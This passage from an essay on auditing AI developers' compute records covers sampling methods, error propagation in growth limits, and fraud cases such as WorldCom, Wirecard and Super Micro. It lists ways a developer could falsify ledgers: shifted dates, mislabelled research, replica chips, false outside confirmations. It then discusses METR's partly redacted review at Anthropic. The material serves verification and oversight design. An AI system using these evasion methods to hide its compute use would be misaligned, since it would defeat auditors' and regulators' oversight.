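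The device would make it difficult to get the results of undeclared work out of the data centre, but it would not stop a company from doing the work or using a secret model inside. It is a stronger safeguard for models than for research findings. The 400-billion-parameter model used in the earlier examples takes up 800 gigabytes. If a company could leak only 1,000 bits a second, it would need about 200 years to copy the model out, but less than a second to send a message saying that a new algorithm had cut the loss by 3%.

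The design depends on someone physically monitoring the building so that no traffic can bypass the device, and it doesn't detect data centres the company hasn't declared. It also focuses on traffic from serving customers. Research clusters, which matter most for a limit on research computing, might need different treatment.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines network taps with a closed testing environment. The auditor's checks would run on the company's data inside that environment, which would release only a disclosure in an agreed format. Neither side would have to trust the other's digital equipment, because the system relies on repeated calculations, cross-checks and physical monitoring. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the repeated calculations if they become practical.

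### Asking the people who ran the jobs

Employees can know about jobs that never entered the ledger. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant staff regularly visit a building the auditor controls. All visits would last the same length of time, so the company couldn't tell who had reported something. During the visit, an employee could check the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer, without the auditor seeing any model code.

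An auditor could check whether the ledger is complete by showing a researcher the jobs recorded under their name for a random week and asking whether any are missing. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with legally protected whistleblowers might be enough to verify how computing is split if the penalties were harsh. It would still prefer auditors who have the same access as privileged employees.

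Interviews work less well when AI agents start most of the jobs, because there may be nobody who remembers a particular experiment. Some staff would still know about the budget, the purpose of a large project or a new building full of chips. But a missing 1% of the total could be thousands of small jobs that nobody noticed.

### How many checks are enough

An auditor can't examine every entry in a ledger with millions of entries, but can check a random sample. If 1% of the entries are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, by the same formula as for rerunning stretches of training. The size of the ledger hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

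The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry. If half of them look genuine even after a check, the chance of detection falls to 78%, and the auditor needs about 600 checks to get back to 95%. An auditor who reads only a job's label and description may well miss half of the false entries, since whoever wrote the false label could also have written the description.

When jobs vary so much in size, the auditor should also draw the sample by chip-hour rather than by entry. Suppose a ledger has a million entries, and one false entry accounts for 1% of all the chip-hours. A random sample of 300 entries has only a 0.03% chance of including it. If the auditor instead draws 300 chip-hours at random and checks the job that each one belongs to, the chance is 95%. Financial auditors call the equivalent method monetary-unit sampling, because every dollar in the accounts has the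 same chance of selection.

Sampling chip-hours also makes it easy to state the result as a limit on the total error. If 300 random chip-hours are all correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the hours are false. A materiality limit of 2%, like the one for the power plant, would require about 150 correct draws, and a limit of 5% would require 59.

The auditor can use the same method to look for missing jobs by sampling from the list of chips instead of the ledger. For example, the auditor might pick chip 714 at 3 a.m. on 9 June and look up what it was doing. If the ledger has no entry for that chip and time, the ledger is incomplete. If it lists the chip as idle, the auditor can check the power reading for that hour. Shavit's snapshots would provide such a sample automatically. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, a cluster of 1,200 chips would produce about 43,800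 a year, each with a time the auditor could look up in the ledger.

Sampling still depends on a complete list of chips. An auditor can't draw chips from a hidden data centre, however large the sample, so sampling can't replace sales records and inspections.

### What the error means for a growth rate

Larsen and Dean argue that their basic scheme for auditing compute disclosures is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies much stronger reasons to cheat. They estimate that additional measures could hold the error to about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has built such a system. They also expect a disclosure requirement to improve companies' own checks, since a chief executive and board who may be liable for a false statement will want to be sure it is true.

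The size of the problem depends on what the 6% refers to. If it is 6% of the figure under audit, a company that reported 100 units could have used about 106. But if it is 6% of all the company's computing, the effect on a smaller category is much larger. A company that reported using 15% of its computing for capabilities research could have used 21%, 40% more than it reported.

For a chained limit, the auditor also has to combine the errors in two years. If each yearly figure is uncertain by 5% and the errors are independent, the uncertainty in their ratio is

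√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7%

In the worst case, this year's true computing total is 5% higher than reported and last year's is 5% lower. The true ratio of this year's total to last year's is then 1.05 ÷ 0.95 = 1.105 times the reported ratio, so a company that reported 58% growth would have grown by 75%.

Honest errors often matter less than this, because errors that repeat every year cancel out. But a company trying to hide growth would avoid repeating the error. It could report everything in the first year and start hiding computing in the second.

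Another way to judge an error is to ask how long honest growth would take to produce the same change. At 58% a year, growing by 6% takes

52 × ln(1.06) ÷ ln(1.58) ≈ 6.6 weeks

An error of 6% in one figure equals about six and a half weeks of allowed growth. If both figures have independent errors of 6%, their ratio is uncertain by about 8.5%, or about nine weeks of allowed growth.

Shorter periods contain less growth to detect. The uncertainty in the ratio is assumed to be 8.5% for every period in the table.

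| Time between the two figures | Growth allowed at 58% a year | Uncertainty as a share of that growth |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 1.8% | 480% |
| One month | 3.9% | 220% |
| Three months | 12.1% | 70% |
| One year | 58% | 15% |

At this level of accuracy, an auditor therefore could not enforce a limit on growth from one two-week disclosure to the next. Frequent disclosures would still be useful, because the auditor could compare each one with the figure for the same two weeks a year earlier. The allowed growth over a year is 58%, so an error of 8.5% is much less likely to change the result.

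## How records are falsified and how it shows

Some honest mistakes overstate the true figure and others understate it, so they partly cancel out. A company that falsifies its records chooses the direction of each error. Under a chained limit, it gains by overstating last year's figure or understating this year's.

Suppose a company used 100 units of computing on research last year and 170 this year, under a rule that allows 58% growth. It has exceeded its limit of 158 units. The table groups the ways it could hide the excess by what is false in the records.

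| What is false | Effect on the growth calculation | Trace it leaves | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Recording 155 units instead of 170 turns 70% growth into 55% | Late or round corrections that bring the total just under the ceiling | Recalculate from the raw logs and compare with electricity use |
| Category | Moving 15 units to another category has the same effect, and the company's total stays correct | Customer service that uses more hours for the same output | Compare the hours with customers' usage and sort a sample of jobs again |
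| Date | Moving 10 units from this year into last year turns 70% growth into 45% | Files, bills or deliveries with a different date | Timestamps and copies that outsiders hold |
| Parentage | None on the company's total, but a model's cumulative compute shrinks | A model much better than its recorded training explains | The lineage tests described earlier |
| Outside confirmation | Makes any of the other falsehoods look verified | A confirmation that reached the auditor through the company | Ask the source directly, then check the source's own records |
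| Missing entry | Leaving out 20 units turns 70% growth into 50% | Chips, bills or electricity with no matching job | Start from the outside evidence and look for the entry |

A false date distorts an audit more than any other falsification of the same size because it changes both years' figures. If a company's true figures are 100 units last year and 170 this year, leaving 10 units out of this year's figure brings it down to 160, which is still over the ceiling. If the company instead moves those 10 units into last year, it reports 160 against 110, and passes because its ceiling rises to 173.8. This works only while last year's figure is still open, so the auditor should check most closely the opening year and jobs that ran over New Year.

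False parentage matters for limits on individual models and for waiting periods, because a missing link in the lineage record can hide that a model was used before its waiting period ended. A surprisingly good model is a reason to look for an undeclared parent, but a better algorithm could also explain its performance.

### Running costs recorded as investment

WorldCom was an American telephone company whose market value peaked at more than $180 billion in 1999, according to the SEC. Its largest expense was carrying calls and data, which it reported quarter after quarter as about 42% of revenue when the real figure was typically over 50%. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003), written for the company's board, traced how its finance staff had hidden the difference.

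In 1999 and 2000, the company's staff released about $3.3 billion from reserves, most of which had been set aside for unpaid bills. By the end of 2000 the large reserves were gone, so they started recording running costs as investment. Accountants charge a running cost against profit at once but spread an investment over several years, so the change raised current profit. Between January 2001 and March 2002, the staff reclassified about $3.5 billion of costs this way. In the second quarter of 2001 alone, reclassifying $560 million turned a loss of $401 million into a profit of $159 million.

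WorldCom had really spent this money, so comparing its total spending with its bank statements would have shown nothing wrong. Research computing labelled as customer service would pass the equivalent test, because the totals for chips, hours and electricity would still match. The auditor must compare the label with something that only real customers produce. In the June ledger described earlier, 200,000 chip-hours of customer service produced 700 billion tokens, or 3.5 million tokens per chip-hour. If a later ledger showed 250,000 chip-hours for the same number of tokens, the rate would fall to 2.8 million. A larger model could also lower the rate, so the auditor should compare rates one model at a time.

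WorldCom's figures contained a similar mismatch. In December 2001, its internal auditors received a chart of capital spending for the first three quarters of the year. It showed $2.9 billion for the division that ran the entire network and $2.3 billion for "Corporate", the head office. One auditor asked what kinds of projects the head office was paying for. The auditors' final report put head-office spending at only $174 million, with a footnote that the total left out "line costs", among other things. The auditors were reviewing operations, not the accounts, and did not pursue the matter.

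In May 2002, WorldCom's internal audit team brought forward a second review and first heard about "prepaid capacity", the label on the transfers. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked the team to wait until the third quarter, but it carried on. The team easily found the first entry once one of its managers had access to the electronic journal. On 17 June, the controller, David Myers, admitted that he had no support for the entries and refused to create any. WorldCom announced $3.852 billion of improper transfers on 25 June. The SEC sued it the next day, and the company filed for bankruptcy within a month. Beresford and colleagues eventually counted more than $9 billion in false or unsupported entries.

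Many of the entries were crude. Staff recorded $334 million on 21 July 2000 and $560 million on 17 July 2001, both after the quarter had ended and without proper support. Handwritten notes for some revenue entries show the gap between the actual figure and the one the company needed. Staff then made entries to fill that gap. The equivalent in a compute ledger would be a batch of jobs that someone relabelled after the period closed, with just enough compute in total to bring research under the ceiling.

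WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, spent roughly 15,000 hours on the 2001 audit without finding that the company had recorded costs as investment. Andersen's team had met in June 2001 to consider how WorldCom might commit fraud, and had listed this method but judged it relatively unlikely. Andersen also asked repeatedly for access to the electronic ledger, and accepted WorldCom's refusals without complaining to the board's audit committee. An auditor who can't search the raw compute ledger should treat that as a reason to withhold approval.

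### Monthly samples that arrived together

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021, and its first compliance period covered emissions from 2019 and 2020. A power plant's emissions are calculated partly from the carbon content of its coal, which laboratories measure from samples. Some companies had not kept their monthly samples from those years. According to S&P Global, the environment ministry found that a Beijing consultancy, Zhongtan Nengtou, knew this and advised them to prepare fake ones. The consultancy had promised in its contract to turn their carbon allowances from a loss into a profit. A report it prepared also contained false figures for coal burned, heat and electricity.

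The falsification was visible in the dates. China Daily reports that some companies submitted their samples together, but the consultancy issued a separate test report for each month.

Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* explains that reports about the consultancy in July 2021 led the ministry to scrutinize the whole market. The ministry sent 31 inspection teams between October and December. In March 2022, it named four verification firms, in Beijing, Shandong and Liaoning, for faking samples, altering test reports or giving false assessments. One firm complained that the government had exaggerated, but the ministry rejected the complaint, according to Carbon Pulse's *China’s environmental regulator rejects company plea over emission data fraud accusations*.

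An AI company could be tempted to fabricate logs when an auditor asks for them from a year when nobody required them. Lodging a hash of the logs now would prove only that they existed by now. A copy that a cloud provider or backup service received at the time would be better evidence. The auditor can also look for anachronisms, such as a March log that names software not released until June.

The consultancy's contract also shows why a firm that is paid for improving a client's allowance should not test the records that determine that allowance.

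### A balance that no bank held

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported about €1.9 billion in accounts in Asia. According to Fortune (2020), Wirecard first claimed to hold the money at OCBC Bank in Singapore, then said in 2019 that the balances had moved to the Philippines. EY, its auditor for 2016 to 2018, saw statements from the Philippine accounts.

OCBC said that neither Wirecard nor its trustee in Singapore had ever had an escrow account with the bank, and the Philippine banks contradicted the statements EY had seen. KPMG, which carried out a special audit, could not confirm that the money existed. DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors* reports that the Philippine central bank then confirmed that the money had never entered the country's financial system. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, owing creditors almost $4 billion.

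Germany's audit watchdog fined Wirecard's auditor, EY, €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, according to RTÉ. EY blamed an elaborate fraud involving parties around the world. Singapore sent two of Wirecard's former finance staff to prison, one for 21 months and the other for 10 (European Business Magazine, *Wirecard Executives Handed Record Prison Sentences*). The former chief executive, Markus Braun, is on trial in Munich and says he was a victim. The judges called this claim baseless in September 2026 (Ostfriesen-Zeitung, *Wirecard-Prozess*). Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives 14 January as the verdict date.

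In a compute audit, the equivalent document would be a cloud provider's statement of the compute hours it supplied. Getting it directly from the provider helps only if the auditor finds the provider's contact details independently. Even then, the provider could have a reason to help a large customer, or the two could have the same owner.

A provider can also be checked against a larger total. The central bank could settle the question about Wirecard because money in Philippine banks would have had to pass through the financial system it oversees. Similarly, a provider can't supply more computing than its chips can do. If it has capacity for 300 units and its customers claim to have bought a total of 330, at least one claim is false.

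### Replica servers at an inspection

An in-person visit can also produce a false confirmation. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia's AI chips to China without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as if for its own use, and the defendants arranged to have them sent on to China. About $510 million worth allegedly went in a few weeks of spring 2025.

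Prosecutors say the defendants set up thousands of non-working replica servers for inspection where the real ones were supposed to be. Some stood in a rented warehouse during the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. Surveillance cameras filmed one defendant and a broker allegedly using a hair dryer to move labels and serial number stickers onto replicas for a US Commerce Department inspection that December.

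*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the manufacturer's compliance team held back shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders increased. The defendants allegedly responded by arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases, which suggested that the buyer had enough data centre space for its orders.

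One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager, has not appeared in court, so the charges against them remain allegations. The company is not a defendant.

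Replica chips could distort a growth audit in either direction. In the first year, they would support an inflated figure for the company's capacity. In a later year, the ledger could list them as idle while the real chips ran elsewhere, and the recorded hours would still add up.

An electricity meter might reveal replica chips that a count of serial numbers would miss. At the idle power assumed earlier, the 200 newer chips in the June ledger would use about 10,000 kilowatt-hours in two weeks, while 200 replicas would use none. A company may have switched real chips off for good reasons, so the auditor should pick some of the machines and ask to see them run a calculation.

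### A gas that nobody reported

Sometimes an activity is never reported, so there is no document to examine. The Montreal Protocol, an international treaty, bans the production of CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer. After 2012, the concentration of CFC-11 in the atmosphere fell more slowly than expected, most likely because of unreported production.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, traced much of the gas without any producer's records. They used measurements from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, then used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, as they explain in Dialogue Earth. The simulations pointed to Shandong, Hebei and surrounding provinces. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year.

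The increase traced to China, about 7,000 tonnes a year, was only 40% to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The global increase was therefore between about 12,000 and 17,500 tonnes a year. Nobody could trace the rest, partly because the monitoring network had no stations in Africa, South America or other parts of Asia.

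CFC-11 emissions fell sharply after the exposure. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) reported lower emissions from the same region. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to roughly their 2008 to 2012 level.

This check worked because the atmosphere collects gas from every producer, including those that file no report. Computing has no equivalent. The closest substitutes are chip sales and regional electricity use, and neither would reveal a small hidden cluster. The check was also slow. The paper that located the increase came about six years after the increase began. In that time, a company under a yearly chained limit could have based several ceilings on a false figure.

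### Whether a long record is harder to fake

In three of these five cases, suspicion began with an odd figure. WorldCom's head office seemed to be spending almost as much on investment as its network, CFC-11 was disappearing too slowly, and the server buyer's orders were growing unusually fast. But an odd figure can have an innocent cause. Proof came from people inside the company at WorldCom, from banks in the Wirecard case, from government inspectors in the coal case, and from air samples in the CFC-11 case.

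One argument for keeping compute ledgers over many years is that a company that lies should find it harder to continue as the record grows, because each new entry has to agree with the earlier ones. The next table shows why this is plausible, using a company that starts with an honest figure of 100 units, then grows by 70% a year while reporting only 58% growth.

| Year | Actual computing | Reported computing | Hidden | Hidden share |
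|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| First | 170 | 158 | 12 | 7% |
| Second | 289 | 250 | 39 | 14% |
| Third | 491 | 394 | 97 | 20% |

By the third year, the company has to hide almost as much computing as it used in total in the first year. Every year it needs more unexplained chips and electricity, and probably more people who know about them.

The SEC's complaint against Myers alleges that WorldCom reduced reserves to overstate its profits by $828 million in the third quarter of 2000 and by at least $407 million in the fourth. Management then thought the risk of discovery was too great to reduce them further, so the staff had to switch to recording costs as investment. These false assets piled up, and Sullivan hoped to get rid of them in a large restructuring charge later in 2002. Several departments had to adjust their records every quarter. By late 2001 some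 employees were resisting, and in May 2002 one accountant said the entries were a reason for leaving.

A company that overstates its opening figure doesn't have to falsify anything afterward, because it can report every later year truthfully and still keep a higher ceiling. The later entries will agree with each other and with the chips, bills and meters. An auditor who finds five accurate years in a row may trust the first figure more, although those years provide no new evidence about it. Similarly, a company that records a false parent for a base model can record all of that model's descendants correctly.

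Consistent figures can also mislead an auditor. WorldCom's staff chose false entries that kept its figures steady from quarter to quarter. Andersen compared the quarters, partly with software that flagged unusual changes, and was reassured to find few. But the telecommunications industry was in a slump, so a cost ratio that stayed at 42% should have looked strange.

The argument for long records therefore applies only to falsehoods that a company has to repeat, such as mislabelled research or missing jobs. Even then, the protection comes mostly from records that other people keep. WorldCom's finance staff could adjust their own accounts, but the network division knew what it had spent, and sales representatives from a supplier, Nortel, asked why they weren't getting their share of the investment WorldCom was reporting. Two years of ledger entries that can be compared with independent meter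 readings and cloud bills would be stronger evidence than ten years of entries that can't be checked against anything outside the company.

### Telling error from intent

Most discrepancies in a ledger with millions of entries will probably be unintentional. Logging servers crash, jobs change purpose halfway through, and careful reviewers can disagree about whether an experiment improves capabilities. The auditor has to correct the figure whatever the cause, but a deliberate error also gives the auditor reason to doubt other figures from the same people.

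When logs are missing, the auditor should ask what else failed at the same time. A crash normally affects every job on the server, and engineers will have reported it that day. A gap is more suspicious if it covers only one team's jobs, or if nobody mentioned it until the auditor asked.

An auditor who doubts how a company has categorized its jobs needs to compare many of them, because a single label proves little. Suppose the auditor finds 40 borderline jobs, and reviewers who don't know the company's limit classify half of them as research, while the company classified only 4 that way. If each label were a coin toss, the company would label 4 or fewer as research about once in 11 million tries. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be honest. A written instruction to treat unclear jobs as customer service would produce the same pattern, so the auditor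 should find out who wrote any such instruction and when. An instruction written before the limit existed is much less worrying than one written in the month when the company was about to exceed it.

Larsen and Dean expect some misreporting without explicit deception, particularly when staff under pressure to meet a target decide which work counts as capabilities research. They also mention deception by executives and conspiracies that leadership doesn't know about. They recommend that each disclosure state explicitly that the company is not mislabelling research or moving it to outside computing. Managers would then find it harder to excuse a large omission as a misunderstanding.

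The strongest sign of intent is a second set of figures. In 2002, WorldCom told analysts to expect about $5 billion in capital spending for the year, while Scott Sullivan, its chief financial officer, was telling the division that did nearly all the spending to spend no more than $2.4 billion. Sullivan had complained to the chief executive in a voicemail a year earlier about "accounting fluff" in the revenue figures. An AI company's managers also need realistic figures to plan their work. If a research budget assumes 170 units and the ledger shows 155, the auditor should ask which figure the managers used to make decisions.

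How a company responds to questions is also evidence. WorldCom's staff altered documents before giving them to Andersen, and Myers had internal auditors locked out of the part of the accounting system that held the adjustments. But poor records don't prove bad faith. Beresford and colleagues found some of the company's accounting papers in piles on a storeroom floor, and their advisers classed $1.107 billion of revenue as questionable without concluding that it was improper. A compute auditor may also have to class some chip-hours as questionable.

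If the auditor finds deliberate falsification, it may also have to withdraw approvals from earlier years, as Andersen did with its opinion on WorldCom's 2001 accounts after the transfers were discovered. Under a chained limit, withdrawing an earlier approval would remove the base for the current ceiling, so the rule should name a substitute in advance, such as the last total that an auditor can confirm without relying on the people involved.

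## What the audit costs compared with a fixed threshold

The cost of auditing a rule depends mainly on how many figures the auditor has to verify and how far back those figures go. The table compares five rules, assuming the chained limit applies to a company's yearly total.

| Rule | Figures to verify | Years of records | Ancestry needed | If one year's records are missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
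| Fixed threshold for each run | One, the size of the run | Only as long as the run lasts | None | Runs from that year go unchecked |
| Fixed threshold on cumulative compute | One for the model and one for each ancestor that counts | Back to the oldest ancestor that counts | Full | Models with an ancestor from that year have only a minimum total |
| Scheduled limit | One per period or model, and a date | The current period, unless ancestors count | Only if the rule counts it | That year goes unchecked, but later ceilings still stand |
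| Chained limit | Two for the first check, then one more each year | At least two, and in a dispute back to the opening year | None for a company's total | Two comparisons fail, and the next year has no ceiling |
| Waiting period | The day each model finished and the day of each use | The wait, plus the time spent building the next model | Full, including models that wrote code or planned experiments | Nobody can show that the company waited that year |

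Auditing a limit on company totals over ten years takes ten verified figures if the limit is scheduled and eleven if it is chained. The chained limit's extra work comes more from each total also setting the next ceiling than from the eleventh figure.

Suppose a company's verified total for year three is 100 units, it has lost its records for year four, and the rule allows 58% growth a year. The auditor could compare year five with year three and allow two years' growth, which gives a ceiling of 249.6 units. But if the company used 120 units in year four, its ceiling for year five should have been 189.6, so losing the records raised its ceiling by about 60 units. Allowing only one year's growth from year three's total gives a ceiling of 158. That removes the reward for losing records, but it also penalizes a company that lost them by accident, such as in a fire.

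### Why the gap could be large

Under a fixed threshold, an auditor needs an accurate estimate only for runs near the threshold. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the auditor estimates a run at 2 × 10^24, the run would be under the threshold even if the true figure were four times the estimate, so the auditor can stop there. Under a chained limit, a company far below its ceiling still needs an accurate total, because that total sets next year's allowance.

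A fixed threshold also makes it easier to exempt small companies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists this as an advantage of such thresholds, since a high enough one excludes start-ups and universities. A chained limit could exempt them too, but a company that outgrew the exemption would need an opening figure from a year when it didn't have to keep records. The rule-maker would therefore have to set a second, lower threshold at which record-keeping begins. If start-ups can grow tenfold in a year, that threshold has to be at most a tenth of the exemption level.

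Changes to the rules add more work. When the rule-maker adopts a new conversion ratio for chips, a regulator using a fixed threshold can apply it to runs that start after a certain date. Under a chained limit, the auditor has to calculate at least one year with both the old ratio and the new one. After a merger, the auditor has to audit the other company's history too, and if the definition of research changes, a year of old jobs has to be sorted again. The company also has to keep its records readable for years, even after the engineers who ran the jobs have left.

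### Why the gap could be small

These arguments depend on a fixed threshold being easy to check, which is true only if the auditor trusts the company to declare every run. As Lifland argues, a rule that requires approval before training works only if the company has no unverified compute it could use to train without approval. The auditor also has to check that the company hasn't split a large run into several small ones.

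Enforcing a fixed threshold takes a lot of work. The most detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Neither limit depends on any company's history, but governments would still have to find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors continuing physical access to them.

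Scher and colleagues would also ban groups of more than about 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s, each running at 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the higher one. Enforcing the thresholds therefore requires knowing where nearly all the chips are, which is also the hardest part of auditing a company's yearly total.

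For a large company, the two audits may even need similar precision. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is 2% of that total, an auditor would have to account for more than 98% of the company's computing to prove that no hidden run reached the threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the auditor could leave almost 20% unexplained.

A threshold on cumulative compute, like the one in the EU's AI Act, already requires a lineage record, but a chained limit on company totals doesn't. Much of the raw data for those totals already exists, because cloud providers log chip-hours for billing and companies log jobs for scheduling. Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute. The extra cost comes from keeping these logs longer, sorting them by purpose and letting an outsider test them.

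The difference in cost therefore depends on how strictly a government would enforce the fixed threshold. If it would accept companies' own reports, a growth audit is a much larger undertaking. If it would send inspectors to count chips, enforcing the threshold already involves most of the expense, and a chained limit adds the opening figure, the restatements and the longer storage.

A fixed threshold for single training runs is cheaper to audit than a limit on all research computing, but it may also achieve less. Lifland warns that delaying training runs without slowing software research lets unused improvements pile up. These improvements could cause a burst of progress once regulators approved the runs, or other developers could steal them. A limit on all research computing would slow some software research.

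### One ceiling for every company

A scheduled limit avoids much of the extra work because the auditor doesn't need an opening figure or last year's total. Since this year's figure doesn't set next year's limit, a company gains nothing by inflating its past figures, and the auditor can safely fill a gap in the logs with a high estimate.

The disadvantage is that the same ceiling affects companies very differently. In this example, the ceiling rises from 100 units this year to 158 next year.

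| Company | Use this year | Change the scheduled limit allows by next year | Ceiling next year under a chained limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Growth of 58% | 158 |
| B | 20 | Growth of 690% | 31.6 |
| C | 200 | None, and it must cut its use by 21% | 316 |

Company B could grow almost eightfold in a year without breaking the rule. That may be acceptable if the aim is to hold back the largest developers, but the rule would not prevent a sudden jump at a smaller one. Company C would break the rule from the first day, whereas a chained limit would preserve its lead.

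Giving every company the same ceiling on its total use also rewards splitting up. If Company A split in two, each half would have a ceiling of 158 units next year, so together they could use 316. The auditor would save time on old records but might need some of it to find out who controls each company. A ceiling on single training runs avoids this problem because a run is the same size whichever company owns it.

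### Prices from other fields

Nobody has priced a growth audit, but related systems give some idea of the scale. US law requires many listed companies to have an outside auditor test their controls over financial reporting. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office examined companies that had just lost their exemption from this test and found that their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change.

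This is similar in kind, because a compute audit would also test whether a record-keeping system works. But those companies already had accounts, auditors and established standards, so the $219,000 paid for one more test of a working system. An AI company would have to pay to build the system as well as for its first compute audit.

The Consolidated Audit Trail, the shared database of US share orders, costs far more. Its 2025 budget was close to $250 million, not counting what brokers spent preparing their reports. But it takes in hundreds of billions of records a day, while Anthropic's analysis of its agents covered little more than a billion decisions over a month. A compute ledger would need much less storage, and the auditor would have to match records between companies only for rented chips.

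Verifying emissions costs small plants more per tonne than large ones. Suppose a verifier charges €20,000 for a site visit and a report. That is less than 4 cents a tonne for the gas-fired plant in the earlier example, which emits 561,000 tonnes a year, but €2 a tonne for a plant that emits 10,000 tonnes. Compute audits would probably follow the same pattern. An audit that took 100,000 hours at $400 an hour would cost $40 million, about 0.1% of what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure in a year. A start-up with a computing budget of $40 million could not pay for the same audit.

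The only official estimate for AI companies is much lower, because it covered only reporting and no outside check of the reports. In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter on planned training runs above 10^26 operations and on large computing clusters. It expected this to take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if divided equally among 15 companies. The proposal was based on Executive Order 14110. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The department had not issued a final rule by then.

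### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A leading AI company could easily afford these sums, but it may find it harder to let outsiders see the figures. The best evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster the company's models were improving and how much of the change was due to AI. METR was measuring growth in capability, but it needed much of the access that a compute auditor would need.

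According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. At 40 hours a week per full-time job, the work took about 1,100 hours, more than three times the yearly reporting time in the 2024 proposal. Arthur Andersen spent almost 14 times as long auditing WorldCom's 2001 accounts and still missed the fraud.

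METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's internal capability index, was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. If a rule had capped progress at 1.5 times the earlier pace, Anthropic would have failed by the first estimate and passed by the second. One of METR's two explanations for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. Even with this much access, METR could not determine the starting point.

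Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. The redactions cover material including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table describing what it had left out. Readers can therefore see what is missing but have to trust METR on much of the reasoning.

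*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how much a public summary can conceal. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording would have been just as accurate if the figure had been 1.2. Using the private version and other internal data, METR also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, 2026).

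A growth auditor who published only "passed" or "failed" would leave the public equally uninformed. The auditor could instead publish the growth rate and its margin of error without the totals behind them. If the limit were 58% and the auditor reported a rate of 55% with a margin of eight points, the public would know that the company might have broken the rule but would learn little about how it trains its models.

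For a compute audit, the more worrying episode is METR's unfinished check of how Anthropic split its computing between capabilities and safety, which is close to what an auditor would do under a cap on research share. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. An auditor enforcing a legal limit would need the right to finish, which METR lacked because it was there by agreement with the company.

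### Evaluators with an employee's access

Anthropic has since made such access a regular arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others. The announcement lists computing and training information among the information the company considers too commercially sensitive to publish. Evaluators see the sensitive material and publish their evidence and conclusions about the risks.

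This arrangement reduces the drawbacks of secrecy, but it makes the public depend on the evaluator's independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company. METR took no payment for its assessment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A financial auditor who depends on a client's fees faces similar pressure, but the law usually requires the client to have an audit.

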